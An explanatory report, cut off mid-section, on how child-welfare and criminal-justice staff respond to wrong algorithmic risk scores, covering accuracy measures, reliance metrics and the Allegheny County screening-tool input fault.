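# How faulty data lead people to follow wrong risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare

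## Risk scores and the people who use them

A risk score is a number or category, computed from recorded data, that estimates a person's or family's chance of a future outcome, such as a new arrest, a missed court date or a child's removal from home. Judges in the United States receive these scores when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Probation officers use them to advise courts, prison staff use them in decisions about leave and parole, and child-abuse hotline staff use them to choose which reports to investigate.

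In all these settings, the score is advice and a person makes the decision. When that person departs from the score's recommendation, practitioners call it an override. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), a study of the tool used in Catalan prisons, cites that article to explain why the tool only supports decisions. Agencies therefore rely on their staff to notice when a score is wrong, and how well staff can do that depends partly on the data behind the score.

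Five tools show the range:

- The Allegheny Family Screening Tool scores reports of suspected child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. It went into use in August 2016 and was, according to Allegheny County's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page, the first of its kind in child welfare.
- The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) gives American judges scores for missed hearings and new arrests before trial. Its makers built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*.
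- COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Its owner, Equivant, publishes little about how it works.
- OxRec, which Oxford University researchers developed on Swedish data, estimates the chance that a suspect or convicted person will reoffend within one or two years. The Dutch probation organisations adopted it.
- RisCanvi informs decisions on leave, transfer and parole in Catalan prisons, according to IRCAI, a research centre on artificial intelligence. Euronews (2024) reported that it combines 43 risk factors into a red, yellow or green level.

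Most risk assessment tools are simpler than the phrase "artificial intelligence" suggests. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal justice, identified only one working tool in that field that uses advanced machine learning, a system at Pennsylvania's parole board. Researchers who tried to reconstruct COMPAS found that it was close to a weighted sum.

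### From records to a score

The Allegheny developers published their full method, which makes it a convenient example. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the second version, which the county has since replaced with a third. The developers began with 82,211 records, one for each child on each report that reached the hotline between April 2010 and July 2014. They kept the 45,801 in which the county had screened the child in, meaning it had accepted the report for investigation. The inputs were 451 variables about the child, the family and the alleged perpetrator, from child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records, among others. The label, the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict, was whether the child went into out-of-home care within two years of the report.

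The developers then fitted a model to about 70 percent of the records and held back the rest to test it. They used LASSO, a form of regression that gives each variable a weight and sets the weight to zero if the variable adds too little. Of the 451 variables, 126 had nonzero weights. For a new report, the software combines the weighted variables into a probability that the child will enter care.

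The call worker sees a score from 1 to 20 instead of the predicted probability of placement. The developers ranked all the predicted probabilities and divided them into twenty groups of equal size, so a score of 20 means that a child is in the top 5 percent of predicted risk. The score doesn't show whether the child's chance of placement is 30 percent or 70 percent. When a report names several children, the software shows only the highest of their scores.

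The PSA applies the same idea with arithmetic simple enough to do by hand. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* lists nine factors, all about age, current charges or criminal history, four of which go into the score for failure to appear in court. The points table in the organization's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) gives one point for a pending charge, one for a prior conviction, two for a single missed hearing in the past two years (four for two or more) and one for an older missed hearing. A defendant with a pending charge, a prior conviction and one recent missed hearing has four points, which convert to a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. One more or one fewer recent missed hearing in the court record would move his score to 5 (six points) or 3 (two points).

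In OxRec, a probation officer answers 13 multiple-choice questions, each with its own weight, and the software returns percentages, which it then sorts into categories. The entry *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register gives the cut-offs. For any new offence within two years, medium risk starts at 30 percent and high risk at 50 percent. For a violent offence, medium starts at 10 percent and high at 30 percent, so the same 30 percent can count as medium or high depending on the offence. The entry describes these cut-offs as scientifically based, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice of a threshold as a normative matter. They seem right, because someone has to decide which kind of error is worse, even if data can help to count both. A low threshold puts more people who would not have reoffended in the high category, and a high one misses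 more of those who will.

### Two decisions

Suppose a teacher phones the Allegheny hotline because a pupil keeps arriving hungry and unwashed. The call screener records the allegation, checks the details with the teacher and against official records, adds anyone else who lives in the household and looks up all the names in the county's data warehouse. Then the screener runs the risk-scoring tool. For most reports, the screen shows a number on a bar that runs from green to red. For some of the highest and lowest scores, it instead shows a notice with a default decision, which a supervisor can override. The screener weighs the result against what the teacher said and decides whether to send an investigator to the family's home. The investigator never sees the score. The county makes more than 80 of these screening decisions a day, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services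 (2024).

The department wanted a tool because screeners already had the records but couldn't make sense of them all in the time they had. It reports that, before 2016, nearly 50 percent of the lowest-risk cases went to an investigator, while screeners turned away a quarter of the highest-risk ones. The county is arguing for its own tool here, and "risk" apparently means risk as ranked by the county's model. Still, the screeners' difficulty is easy to believe, because the records on one report can run to hundreds of separate items.

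The Dutch procedure gave the person using the score more time. When a prosecutor asked the probation service for advice about a man under arrest, a probation officer interviewed him, consulted people who knew him, retrieved his judicial records and assessed nine areas of his life, including housing, money, addiction and attitude. The officer also completed the risk tool OxRec, compared its estimate with their own, and either adopted OxRec's estimate or gave reasons for departing from it. The officer's report went to the man, the prosecutor and the judge, who could take it into account in sentencing. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), by the Dutch justice inspectorate, Inspectie JenV, found that OxRec's software had contained wrong formulas since 2018, and the probation service decided to pause the tool.

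### Recorded facts, unrecorded facts and noise

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a compact way to describe what differs between the tool and the person. Call the future outcome Y. The tool's prediction is a function of recorded facts alone, such as age, charges and criminal history:

tool's prediction = f(X)

The person can use the same recorded facts X. The person may also have case-specific facts that the data do not contain, which the two authors label U (for "unobservables"); their examples are an expression of remorse and a gang tattoo. And the person takes in cues that carry little or no information about the outcome, such as a defendant's demeanour, along with disturbances like the judge's own fatigue. These are noise, written ε:

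person's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

U is the reason for keeping a person in the decision, and ε is the drawback. A judge has to guess which of the two a courtroom cue reflects. A defendant who weeps may be showing remorse that bears on his future conduct, or he may simply be frightened.

Developers can also move information between X and U when they change a tool. The first Allegheny model did not use the caller's allegations. The second did, partly because screeners had always relied on them. The type of allegation thus moved from U into X, while the teacher's exact words, and her hesitation over them, stayed outside the data. X can also contain errors. The Allegheny screeners can look up the same administrative records that the software uses to compute the score, so a false entry can both mislead the screener and distort the score.

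A prediction is only part of a decision. Judges also consider deterrence and just punishment, and hotline staff consider whether someone has investigated the family recently. A person can accept a score as a fair estimate of risk and still reasonably decide against it.

### How accurate the scores are

The research repeatedly uses two measures of accuracy. The first, the area under the curve (AUC), measures how well scores rank people. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who went on to have the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

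The tools in use have AUCs well below 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review by Desmarais and colleagues (2021) that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA. Fazel and colleagues (2022) found AUCs from 0.57 to 0.75 for nine tools used in sentencing in studies with more than 500 people, and from 0.42 to 0.82 once they included smaller studies. At an AUC of 0.70, if we compare a person who gets into trouble with one who stays out of it, the one who stays out of trouble has the higher score roughly three times in ten. The second Allegheny model had an AUC of 0.76 overall, 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for other children.

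Vaithianathan and colleagues concede that the AUC they first published for the original Allegheny model, between 0.77 and 0.78, was too high. They had kept children in the training set out of the test set, but not their siblings, so some of the families used to test the model had also been used to train it.

The second measure is calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. In an example from Inspectie JenV, if 100 people each have a predicted risk of 20 percent, about 20 of them should reoffend, and if only 10 do, the tool has overstated the risk for that group. A tool can do well on calibration or AUC and badly on the other. If all of a tool's probabilities were halved, the AUC would stay the same because the ranking would not change, but the percentages would be badly wrong. A tool that gave everybody the average risk would be well calibrated overall but useless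 for telling people apart. Very few validation studies of justice tools report calibration, even though OxRec's categories depend on the percentages being right.

Mistaken forecasts are routine even when every input is accurate and the software works. If a perfectly calibrated tool gives 100 people a 20 percent risk of reoffending, about 80 of them will not reoffend, and nobody can say beforehand which ones.

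### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to follow a tool despite available information that it is wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a study of the Allegheny hotline, divide it into two kinds of error. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. For example, a screener might close a report with a low score even though the caller described an alarming injury. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence. For example, a screener might send an investigator because the score is high, even though the call made clear that the report concerned a different family.

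Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard a tool, especially after seeing it err. It costs accuracy whenever the tool would have been right.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that much of the research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine, comes from aircraft cockpits, medical diagnosis and industrial control rooms, where a correct answer exists at the time and the person could in principle find it. Research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a tool after seeing it make mistakes, has mostly dealt with forecasts of human behaviour, which any forecaster, human or machine, will sometimes get wrong. Risk scores are forecasts of this kind. Even a sound tool will give high scores to some cases in which the predicted harm never happens, and a screener who has seen several such cases may stop trusting it. It would therefore be a mistake to apply findings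 about pilots directly to judges. In the field studies they review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find frequent overrides and no sign of over-reliance.

### Dataset-level factors

Whether a person catches a wrong score depends partly on the case, the user and the design of the screen. A caller may be too vague for the screener to form an independent view. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies that link automation bias to people's experience and their confidence in their own decisions. A red bar or a default answer on the screen may also influence the choice.

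A dataset-level factor is a property of the whole dataset behind a tool: its labels, inputs, base rates (how common the outcome is), coverage or age. In Allegheny County, for example, the definitions and categories of behavioural health diagnoses changed in the county's source systems in the years after the developers collected their training data. The classifications the model had learned from no longer matched those in live records. Vaithianathan and colleagues noticed the mismatch, found no way to reconcile the old definitions with the new, and dropped most of the behavioural health inputs from the second version.

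A screener could hardly have found the fault. Each family's file would have looked normal, with a valid diagnosis in the proper field, and comparing families would not have helped because the change affected all the records. Single outcomes are also a poor guide. If a man with a 20 percent score reoffends, that is not evidence of a fault, since one in five men with that score is expected to reoffend. Someone would have to follow a large group of people with that score for two years and count how many reoffend to discover that the figure should have been 10 percent. Probation officers are badly placed to do this because, as Inspectie JenV notes, they often never learn whether the people they advised on reoffended.

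## What counts as a wrong score, and as following it

To measure how often its screeners follow wrong scores, a county first has to decide when a score counts as wrong. It also has to distinguish screeners who followed the score from those who would have made the same decision without it. Researchers make these distinctions differently, so two studies of the same decisions could report quite different rates.

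### Four meanings of "wrong"

A score is miscomputed if the software used a false input or a wrong formula, as happened with OxRec. An auditor who has the inputs, the formula and the correct records can find this fault without waiting to see what the person does, and a single case may be enough. With the PSA, a defence lawyer could add up the points by hand and compare them with the client's court file. The Allegheny screeners had less to check, because they saw the score without its inputs. When some database queries there wrongly returned zeros, De-Arteaga and colleagues measured the effect by recomputing the scores and comparing them with the ones the screeners had seen.

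Recomputing the score doesn't help if the record itself is false. If a clerk has entered someone else's conviction in a defendant's file, a second calculation from that file will give the same wrong score. Only someone who knows the facts, often the defendant, can catch the mistake.

A score is miscalibrated if the calculation is correct but the predicted risk is too high or too low for the people the agency assesses. If a tool predicts a 20 percent risk of reoffending where the true rate is 10 percent, a probation officer who follows up 20 people will typically see two reoffend instead of the expected four. This is weak evidence of a fault, because two or fewer would reoffend about one time in five even if the true rate were 20 percent. If the agency follows up 100 people and 10 reoffend, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a count that low would occur less than one time in a hundred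 at a true rate of 20 percent. The agency's analysts can therefore find the fault, although they cannot observe what people in detention would have done if released.

The analysts also need to check whether a score is accurate within relevant groups, such as men and women. If 50 men and 50 women all have a score of 20 percent, and 15 of the men and 5 of the women reoffend, the score is right for the hundred people together but too low for the men, who reoffend at 30 percent, and too high for the women, who reoffend at 10 percent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite evidence that ignoring gender can lead a tool to overstate women's risk.

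A score is mistargeted if it predicts its label well but the label isn't what the decision-maker cares about. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, argue that developers often build an algorithm to predict one thing when they hope to predict another. A tool might predict rearrest very accurately but still misrepresent reoffending, because many crimes never reach the police and some areas have more officers than others. A validation study that tests the score against rearrest would not detect the problem. Finding it requires knowing how the label is produced and comparing the label with other evidence of the outcome.

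Sometimes the label suits the tool's purpose, but the user takes the score to measure something else. According to *Risk Assessment Explained*, from the American criminal justice news site The Appeal, people sometimes treat scores for the chance that a defendant will return to court as if they measured the risk of a new offence. A judge could discover this mistake by reading the tool's documentation.

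Finally, people call a score wrong when the predicted event did not happen, or when it happened to someone with a low score. Anyone who learns the outcome can see that the forecast failed, but sound scores also produce failed forecasts, so the failure alone does not show an error in the score. A single outcome is only weak evidence of whether a score is correct. Suppose a person's score is 20 percent, and their true risk is either 20 percent or 10 percent. If the predicted event does not happen, that outcome had an 80 percent chance if the risk was 20 percent and a 90 percent chance if it was 10 percent, so it favours the lower risk by only 9 to 8.

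Researchers nevertheless count failed forecasts as errors. In the standard terms, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use, a false positive is a person in the high-risk category who does not reoffend, and a false negative is a person in the low-risk category who does. Counts of these errors help an agency compare two tools or two thresholds, but they don't identify the cases in which a judge should have known better.

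In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) distinguish a tool's systematic errors, which have a pattern that a person can learn to recognise, from its random errors, which nobody can pick out. If all the errors were random, the most accurate policy would be to follow the tool every time if it was better than the person on average, and never if it was worse. Reviewing cases one by one improves accuracy only when a person can recognise some of the errors.

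A sound score can also be a poor guide to a particular child if the screener has information that the score doesn't reflect. Suppose 5 percent of children with a certain kind of record later enter care, and the tool reports 5 percent. A caller then describes a toddler with that kind of record whose parents leave him alone overnight. The 5 percent is still right for children with that record, but it is no longer the best estimate for this boy. A screener who closes the report because the score is low makes a serious mistake, even though an audit would find no fault in the tool.

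### Agreement, reliance and deference

Suppose three screeners see the same wrongly high score and each sends an investigator. Anna had decided to send one before she ran the tool. Ben had no firm view and decided based on the score. Carla had meant to close the report but changed her mind when she saw the score.

All three agree with the score, which means only that their decisions match it, and the three decisions would look identical in the county's files. Ben and Carla also rely on it. Schemmer and colleagues treat reliance as behaviour that follows from advice, and trust as an attitude, so a person can rely on a tool she doesn't much trust. Only Carla defers, meaning that she gives up her own judgment, which differed from the score.

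Two common measures of how often people follow advice don't account for whether the advice was right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes them as the agreement fraction, which is the share of decisions that match the advice, and the switch fraction, which is the share in which people change their first decision after seeing the advice.

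The switch fraction can also be low for an uninteresting reason. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, saw a computer program's prediction, and then predicted again. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants changed their predictions in 7 percent of cases. That seems to show very little deference, but a participant who already agreed with the program had no reason to switch. If the two had agreed at first in 80 percent of cases, and if every change was towards the program, participants would have given way in 35 percent of their disagreements. (The 80 percent is invented, to show how much depends on it.)

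### Measuring reliance

Schemmer and colleagues avoid this problem by using only the cases in which the person's first judgment and the advice differ. For a yes-or-no question, one of the two must then be right, which leaves four outcomes:

| First judgment | Score | Final judgment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |
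| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance (over-reliance) |

They then calculate two ratios, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = cases of correct AI reliance ÷ all cases with a wrong first judgment and a right score

RSR = cases of correct self-reliance ÷ all cases with a right first judgment and a wrong score

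A hypothetical screener handles 100 reports, and her first judgment differs from the score in 30 of them. The score is right in 20 of those, and she switches to it in 12, so her RAIR is 12/20, or 0.6. The score is wrong in the other 10, and she keeps her own judgment in 8, so her RSR is 8/10, or 0.8. If she accepted every score, her RAIR would be 1 and her RSR 0, while if she ignored every score, her RAIR would be 0 and her RSR 1.

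The calculation leaves out the remaining 70 reports. When the first judgment, the score and the final judgment are all the same, nobody can tell whether the screener relied on the tool or on her own judgment. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on unbalanced training data, excludes such cases for the same reason. Occasionally a person and a tool make the same mistake and the person then corrects it. Schemmer and colleagues doubt that this correction, though useful, counts as reliance on either.

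Many researchers count differently. Ten of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review use what the review calls the traditional view, in which anyone who ends up with the tool's wrong answer has over-relied on it. Anna would count as over-reliant under this view, although she had chosen to investigate before she saw the score. Another ten use Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which would leave her out. The last two use a scheme in which a case like hers is called "detrimental reliance". Anyone comparing published rates of over-reliance therefore has to check which cases they include.

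It also helps to keep the two ratios separate because, if most advice is right, people can improve an overall measure of appropriate reliance simply by accepting more of it. In an experiment on AI advice with and without explanations in words, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a measure by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers cautioned against concluding that explanations had helped people tell good advice from bad. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* similarly criticizes researchers for often confusing how much people rely on a tool with how good their decisions are.

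These measures require a record of what the person thought before seeing the score. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) explicitly assumes that the researcher has access to this earlier prediction. An experimenter can ask for it, but in a working hotline, the screener may run the tool before forming a view, and the file may contain only the final decision. Asking for a first judgment may also change what people do. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* suggests that participants in the Grgić-Hlača experiment may have resisted the program partly because they had already committed to an answer.

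Laboratory rates are a weak guide to courts for other reasons too. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices. Schemmer and colleagues recruited 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Their model was right 86 percent of the time, but they selected the 16 reviews so that its advice was wrong on half of them. They also knew in advance which reviews were fake.

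When a judge sees a forecast, there is no correct answer yet. If researchers apply the same ratios to reoffending and use the eventual outcome as the correct answer, every failed forecast counts as wrong advice. For example, a judge might at first expect a man to reoffend, then accept a sound estimate of 20 percent and release him. If he then reoffends, as one in five such men would, the researchers would count the judge as over-reliant, although she did nothing wrong. For the same reason, no judge could score 1 on both ratios, and Schemmer and colleagues consider such a score a theoretical goal even for their own kind of task.

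### Errors that the person and the tool share

People can end up agreeing with many wrong scores even if they rarely defer. Let q be the chance that a person would make the score's error without any help from the tool. Let d be the chance that a person who would have been right switches to the wrong score, which is 1 − RSR. If people whose first judgment matches the score keep it, the wrong score prevails with probability

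q + (1 − q)d

The following numbers are illustrative. Set d at 0.1, so that people with a correct judgment give it up one time in ten. If q is 0.2, the wrong score prevails in 28 percent of cases. If q is 0.6, it prevails in 64 percent. Out of 100 wrong scores:

| | q = 0.2 | q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Person makes the same error unaided | 20 | 60 |
| Person switches to the wrong score | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong score prevails | 28 | 64 |

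Agreement with wrong scores has risen from 28 to 64 percent, while the number of people who gave way has halved. A researcher who uses the traditional view would report a rise in over-reliance, but one who uses Schemmer and colleagues' ratios would report no change, because the RSR is 0.9 both times.

Shared data can raise q in this way. If a database attributes a stranger's criminal record to a child's father, a screener who reads the file may reach the same alarming conclusion as the software because both rely on that record. Training her to be more sceptical of scores would help little. In the example with q at 0.6, eliminating deference completely would prevent only 4 of the 64 bad decisions. Preventing the other 60 would require evidence from another source, such as a phone call to the father.

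The formula treats d as fixed, but a screener with a confusing file may be less sure of herself and so easier to sway. It also leaves out the reassurance that a matching score can give. A screener who has misread a file might look again if the score differed from her judgment, but a wrong score that matches it gives her no reason to. She has not deferred, since she never changed her mind, but the tool has still contributed to the mistake.

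### Decisions that depend on more than risk

A judge's decision to detain someone usually depends on more than a prediction of risk, although the examples so far have treated decisions as predictions. It also depends on payoffs, meaning anything the judge hopes to gain or avoid. If the data leave out some of these payoffs, a researcher cannot work backwards from the decision to the judge's estimate of risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the omitted-payoff problem.

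Consider two families whose children each have a 30 percent chance of serious harm. Let p be that chance, B the benefit of an investigation if the child is in danger, and K its cost in staff time and distress to the family. An investigation is worthwhile if

p × B > K

Suppose a screener accepts the tool's estimate of 30 percent for two families, and K is 10 in both cases, in arbitrary units. Nobody has visited the first family before, and B is 50, so the expected benefit is 15 and she should send someone. An investigator visited the second family last week, and another visit would add little. If B is only 20, the expected benefit is 6 and she should close the report. A researcher who saw only the scores and decisions might conclude that she had ignored the tool in one of the cases.

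For this reason, De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish trust in a score from adherence to it. *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (2021) reports a similar gap in criminal justice. The researchers asked members of the public to predict rearrest and found that, unlike these predictions, judges' decisions depended partly on factors unrelated to the likelihood of rearrest. An experiment on prediction therefore can't show directly how a judge would sentence.

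One way to limit the problem is to study decisions in which the law allows few other aims. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) chose pretrial release for *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* because the law makes that decision depend on what the defendant would do if released. Even then, judges may care about outcomes other than the one an algorithm predicts. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the team checked whether concern for defendants' jobs or marriages could explain its results, and the results held up.

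Unrecorded aims don't explain every override. In the same study, judges tended to release high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious. A judge could defend that pattern at sentencing as punishment in proportion to the crime, but in a decision that the law ties to future conduct, it looks more like a mistake about risk. Agreement with a score is also ambiguous. A judge who detains a man with a wrongly high score may have believed the score, or may have ignored it and responded to the charge.

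### Two hard cases

A caller to the Allegheny hotline names the mother's boyfriend as the person who hurt a child. The tool uses his record and returns a high score. Weeks later the county establishes that it was an uncle with no record, and a recalculation gives a low score. De-Arteaga and colleagues found this kind of mismatch when they recomputed old scores, and they separated it from the faulty database queries. That seems right, because the software correctly used what the county knew on the day and had no fault to fix. The score was still miscomputed in the sense that one of its inputs was false, and a screener who doubted the caller's account would have had good reason to discount the score. If the boyfriend had instead moved out after the call, the score would have been correct when the screener saw it, and a later recalculation would describe a new situation.

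The other case involves an approval rule. In the period that De-Arteaga and colleagues studied, a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close a report if the score for placement in care was 18 or higher. A screener might correctly believe that such a score is too high but send an investigator anyway because she doesn't want to argue with her supervisor. By Schemmer and colleagues' definition, she has over-relied on the tool, because the definition concerns behaviour and she abandoned a correct decision. But she never accepted the score as an estimate of risk, and she would have closed the report if she hadn't needed approval, so it is more accurate to say that she deferred to the rule. Training on automation bias wouldn't change her decision, but an easier way to obtain approval might. The county could distinguish her case from Carla's only if it asked screeners to record their own estimate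 of the risk separately from the decision.

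## Wrong inputs and wrong formulas

When Allegheny County launched its screening tool in August 2016, the software calculated some scores from wrong inputs. Researchers could not ethically show false scores to child-abuse hotline staff as an experiment, so the fault gave them a rare chance to see how trained staff use miscomputed scores in real cases. Calculation errors in the sentences recommended to Maryland judges and wrong formulas in the Dutch tool OxRec are useful comparisons.

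### The fault in Allegheny County

The first version of the Allegheny tool used two models. One estimated the probability that a child would be placed in out-of-home care, and the other estimated the probability that someone would call the hotline about the child again. (People disagree about whether either outcome is a good measure of danger.) The software converted each probability to a score from 1 to 20, and the screener saw only the highest score across both models and all the children on the report. If the only child on a report scored 15 for another call and 17 for placement, the screener saw 17.

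Only the placement model determined whether closing a report required a supervisor's approval. If any child scored 18 or more on that model, the software labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in". If a report scored 19 for another call and 12 for placement, the software displayed the 19, but closing the report required no approval.

The software fetched its inputs from the county's databases in real time, and some queries returned a zero or a "no" when the records held something else. For example, the software might score a mother with four earlier reports as if she had none. Because a long history usually raises the predicted risk, a false zero would tend to make the score too low, although it could raise the score if the missing item would have lowered it. Other mismatches arose because the county had learned something new about the case after the call.

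De-Arteaga and colleagues published a fuller statistical analysis of the data in 2022. Of 10,946 reports after the launch, 5,836 (53 percent) had a lower score than a later recalculation produced, 2,652 (24 percent) had a higher score, and only 2,458 (22 percent) had the same score. Many of the differences were small, but the fault affected the approval rule more seriously. Of the 2,849 reports that should have had the mandatory label, 1,958 (69 percent) didn't have it. Only 41 reports had the label by mistake.

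A separate fault made newborns' scores appear as 0 for the first four months, until the county fixed it at the end of November 2016. Because the scale starts at 1, screeners could see at once that 0 was not a real score. The false zeros among the inputs were much harder to notice because they produced ordinary scores such as 9 or 14.

### What the screeners did

For their first analysis, De-Arteaga and colleagues kept only the reports on which a screener had seen a score and could choose whether to investigate. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate, such as those of bodily injury or sexual abuse, and reports about families already under investigation. The remaining 11,802 reports covered 27,575 records of individual children.

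Among reports with the same displayed score, screeners accepted a different share when the score was wrong than when it was right, so they weren't following the screen blindly. When the screen showed a score from 11 to 15, they accepted almost 60 percent of the reports whose scores were too low and about 30 percent of the others. They also accepted around 30 percent of the reports with the lowest displayed scores, but very few of those whose recomputed scores were that low. Even when the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low, they sent an investigator about as often as for reports with a mandatory label.

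Scores that were too high had a different effect. Screeners accepted these reports about as often as correctly scored reports with the same displayed score, except in the highest range, where they accepted noticeably fewer of the overestimated ones. For example, they treated a family whose score should have been 9 but was displayed as 13 much like any other family with a 13.

Screeners also seem to have corrected somewhat for wrong mandatory labels. They accepted 66 percent of all reports that had the label, but 57 percent of those that had it by mistake. This is the weakest of the results because so few reports had a wrong label. The later analysis had 41, so chance alone could move the 57 percent figure by about 15 points in either direction, and the true share might well be 66 percent.

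### Correction or indifference

In all these comparisons, a "wrong" score is one that differs from the model's own recomputed score. The researchers had no direct measure of how much danger each child was in. This matters because a screener who ignored the tool could produce much the same pattern as one who caught its mistakes.

Suppose the screen shows a score of 13 for two families. The first score is correct, but the second should be 19, because the queries missed three earlier removals of children from the home. A screener who never looks at scores reads both files, finds the removals and sends an investigator only to the second family. In the researchers' data, her decision looks like the correction of an error, although she never saw the score.

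Screeners' decisions already followed the recomputed score quite closely before the county had any tool. In the 2022 analysis by De-Arteaga and colleagues, the correlation between that score and the share of reports accepted was 0.90 before the launch, when screeners had only the call and the records, and 0.98 afterwards.

That rise is one reason to doubt that screeners simply ignored the tool. After the launch, they accepted more of the reports that belonged above the placement threshold (77 percent, up from 65) and fewer of the rest (49 percent, down from 61). The researchers also compared 2015 with the first half of 2016, before the tool existed, and found no similar change. (These percentages can't be set beside those from the 2020 paper. The overall share of accepted reports after the launch was about 45 percent there and 57 percent here.)

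But screeners accepted reports that belonged above the threshold at about the same rate whether or not the mandatory label appeared. If the label had caused the increase, the reports without it should have been accepted less often. De-Arteaga and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Most of the unlabelled reports still showed fairly high scores, with only 10 percent off by more than five points, so the scores were still a useful warning. The launch may also have led staff to pay more attention to family history in the records. If it did, the tool changed decisions partly by changing what screeners looked for, and a wrong score would have mattered less.

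The 2022 analysis also used a regression to compare reports with the same recomputed score but different errors in the score shown to screeners, controlling for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. Screeners who followed the shown score would accept reports less often when it was too low than when it was correct, while screeners who ignored it or perfectly corrected every error would accept both kinds equally often.

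Neither prediction held. Screeners accepted underestimated reports more often than correctly scored ones, with odds about 1.7 times as high. For example, if they accepted 50 of 100 correctly scored reports, they would accept about 63 of 100 otherwise similar reports whose scores were too low. Correcting the errors should at most have made the acceptance rates equal, so something else must have differed between the two groups.

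The fault probably explains the difference, because the errors weren't random. The researchers could partly predict the size of the error from other information about the case, and the underestimated families apparently had problems that even the recomputed score did not fully reflect. Outcomes after the investigator's visit are consistent with this explanation. Among the reports that screeners accepted, the odds that the county offered services or reopened an old case were about 2.8 times as high for underestimated reports as for comparable ones.

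This follow-up makes the result more convincing than the screening decisions alone would. The screeners were evidently using information that the shown score lacked, and investigators often agreed that the family needed help. But nobody knows what an investigator would have found in the reports that screeners closed, and opening a case is also a staff decision that may draw on some of the same records.

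It is unclear whether screeners recognised that particular scores were wrong. To find out, researchers would need to identify the reports from before the launch that the fault would have affected, and check whether screeners were already accepting them more often. De-Arteaga and colleagues couldn't do this because neither they nor the county could reproduce the fault. Their evidence shows that screeners didn't follow the scores blindly, but it doesn't show whether they distrusted suspiciously low scores or read the files and gave all scores little weight. Either response would help a child whose risk was underestimated, but if most screeners gave all scores little weight, the county would lose much of the benefit of the correct ones.

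### Why scores that were too high fared differently

The regression also confirmed that screeners were less good at resisting overestimates. Their odds of accepting a report with an overestimated score were about 1.2 times their odds of accepting a correctly scored report with the same recomputed score. Some of these extra visits may have been justified, because investigators did not open cases less often for these families.

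The 41 wrong labels are more worrying. Reports with these labels had about 2.4 times the odds of being accepted as similar reports without a label, and investigators were less likely to find a reason to open a case. With so few reports, neither result met the researchers' strict standard for statistical significance. The researchers describe the pattern as a slight tendency towards automation bias.

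This result is consistent with the earlier figures of 57 and 66 percent because the comparisons differ. The earlier figures compared wrong labels with all labels, while the regression compared wrongly labeled reports with similar reports that had no label. A wrong label could lead to more visits than the family's true score would have, but fewer than a correct label.

The asymmetry has plausible explanations, though neither analysis tested them. When a score is too low because the software missed three earlier removals, the screener can find those removals and point to them. When it is too high, she has to satisfy herself that nothing in the file justifies it, which is harder to demonstrate. If the report has a mandatory label, she also has to persuade a supervisor. The consequences of a mistake differ too, since an unnecessary visit is distressing, but closing a report on a child in danger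 can be much worse.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to the original records helped, as did many screeners' experience of working without a score. They are less sure whether it helped that the screen showed the score without its inputs. A list of inputs might have exposed the fault, since a screener could have noticed that it showed zero earlier reports despite a thick file. But she might also have read the list and decided that she did not need to open the file.

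### Calculation errors in Maryland

De-Arteaga and colleagues identify Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) as the study closest to their own. It used errors people made when calculating the sentences recommended to judges in Maryland courts. Such errors can serve as a natural experiment when they are unrelated to the case, because researchers can compare sentences given after a wrong recommendation with those given in similar cases after a correct one.

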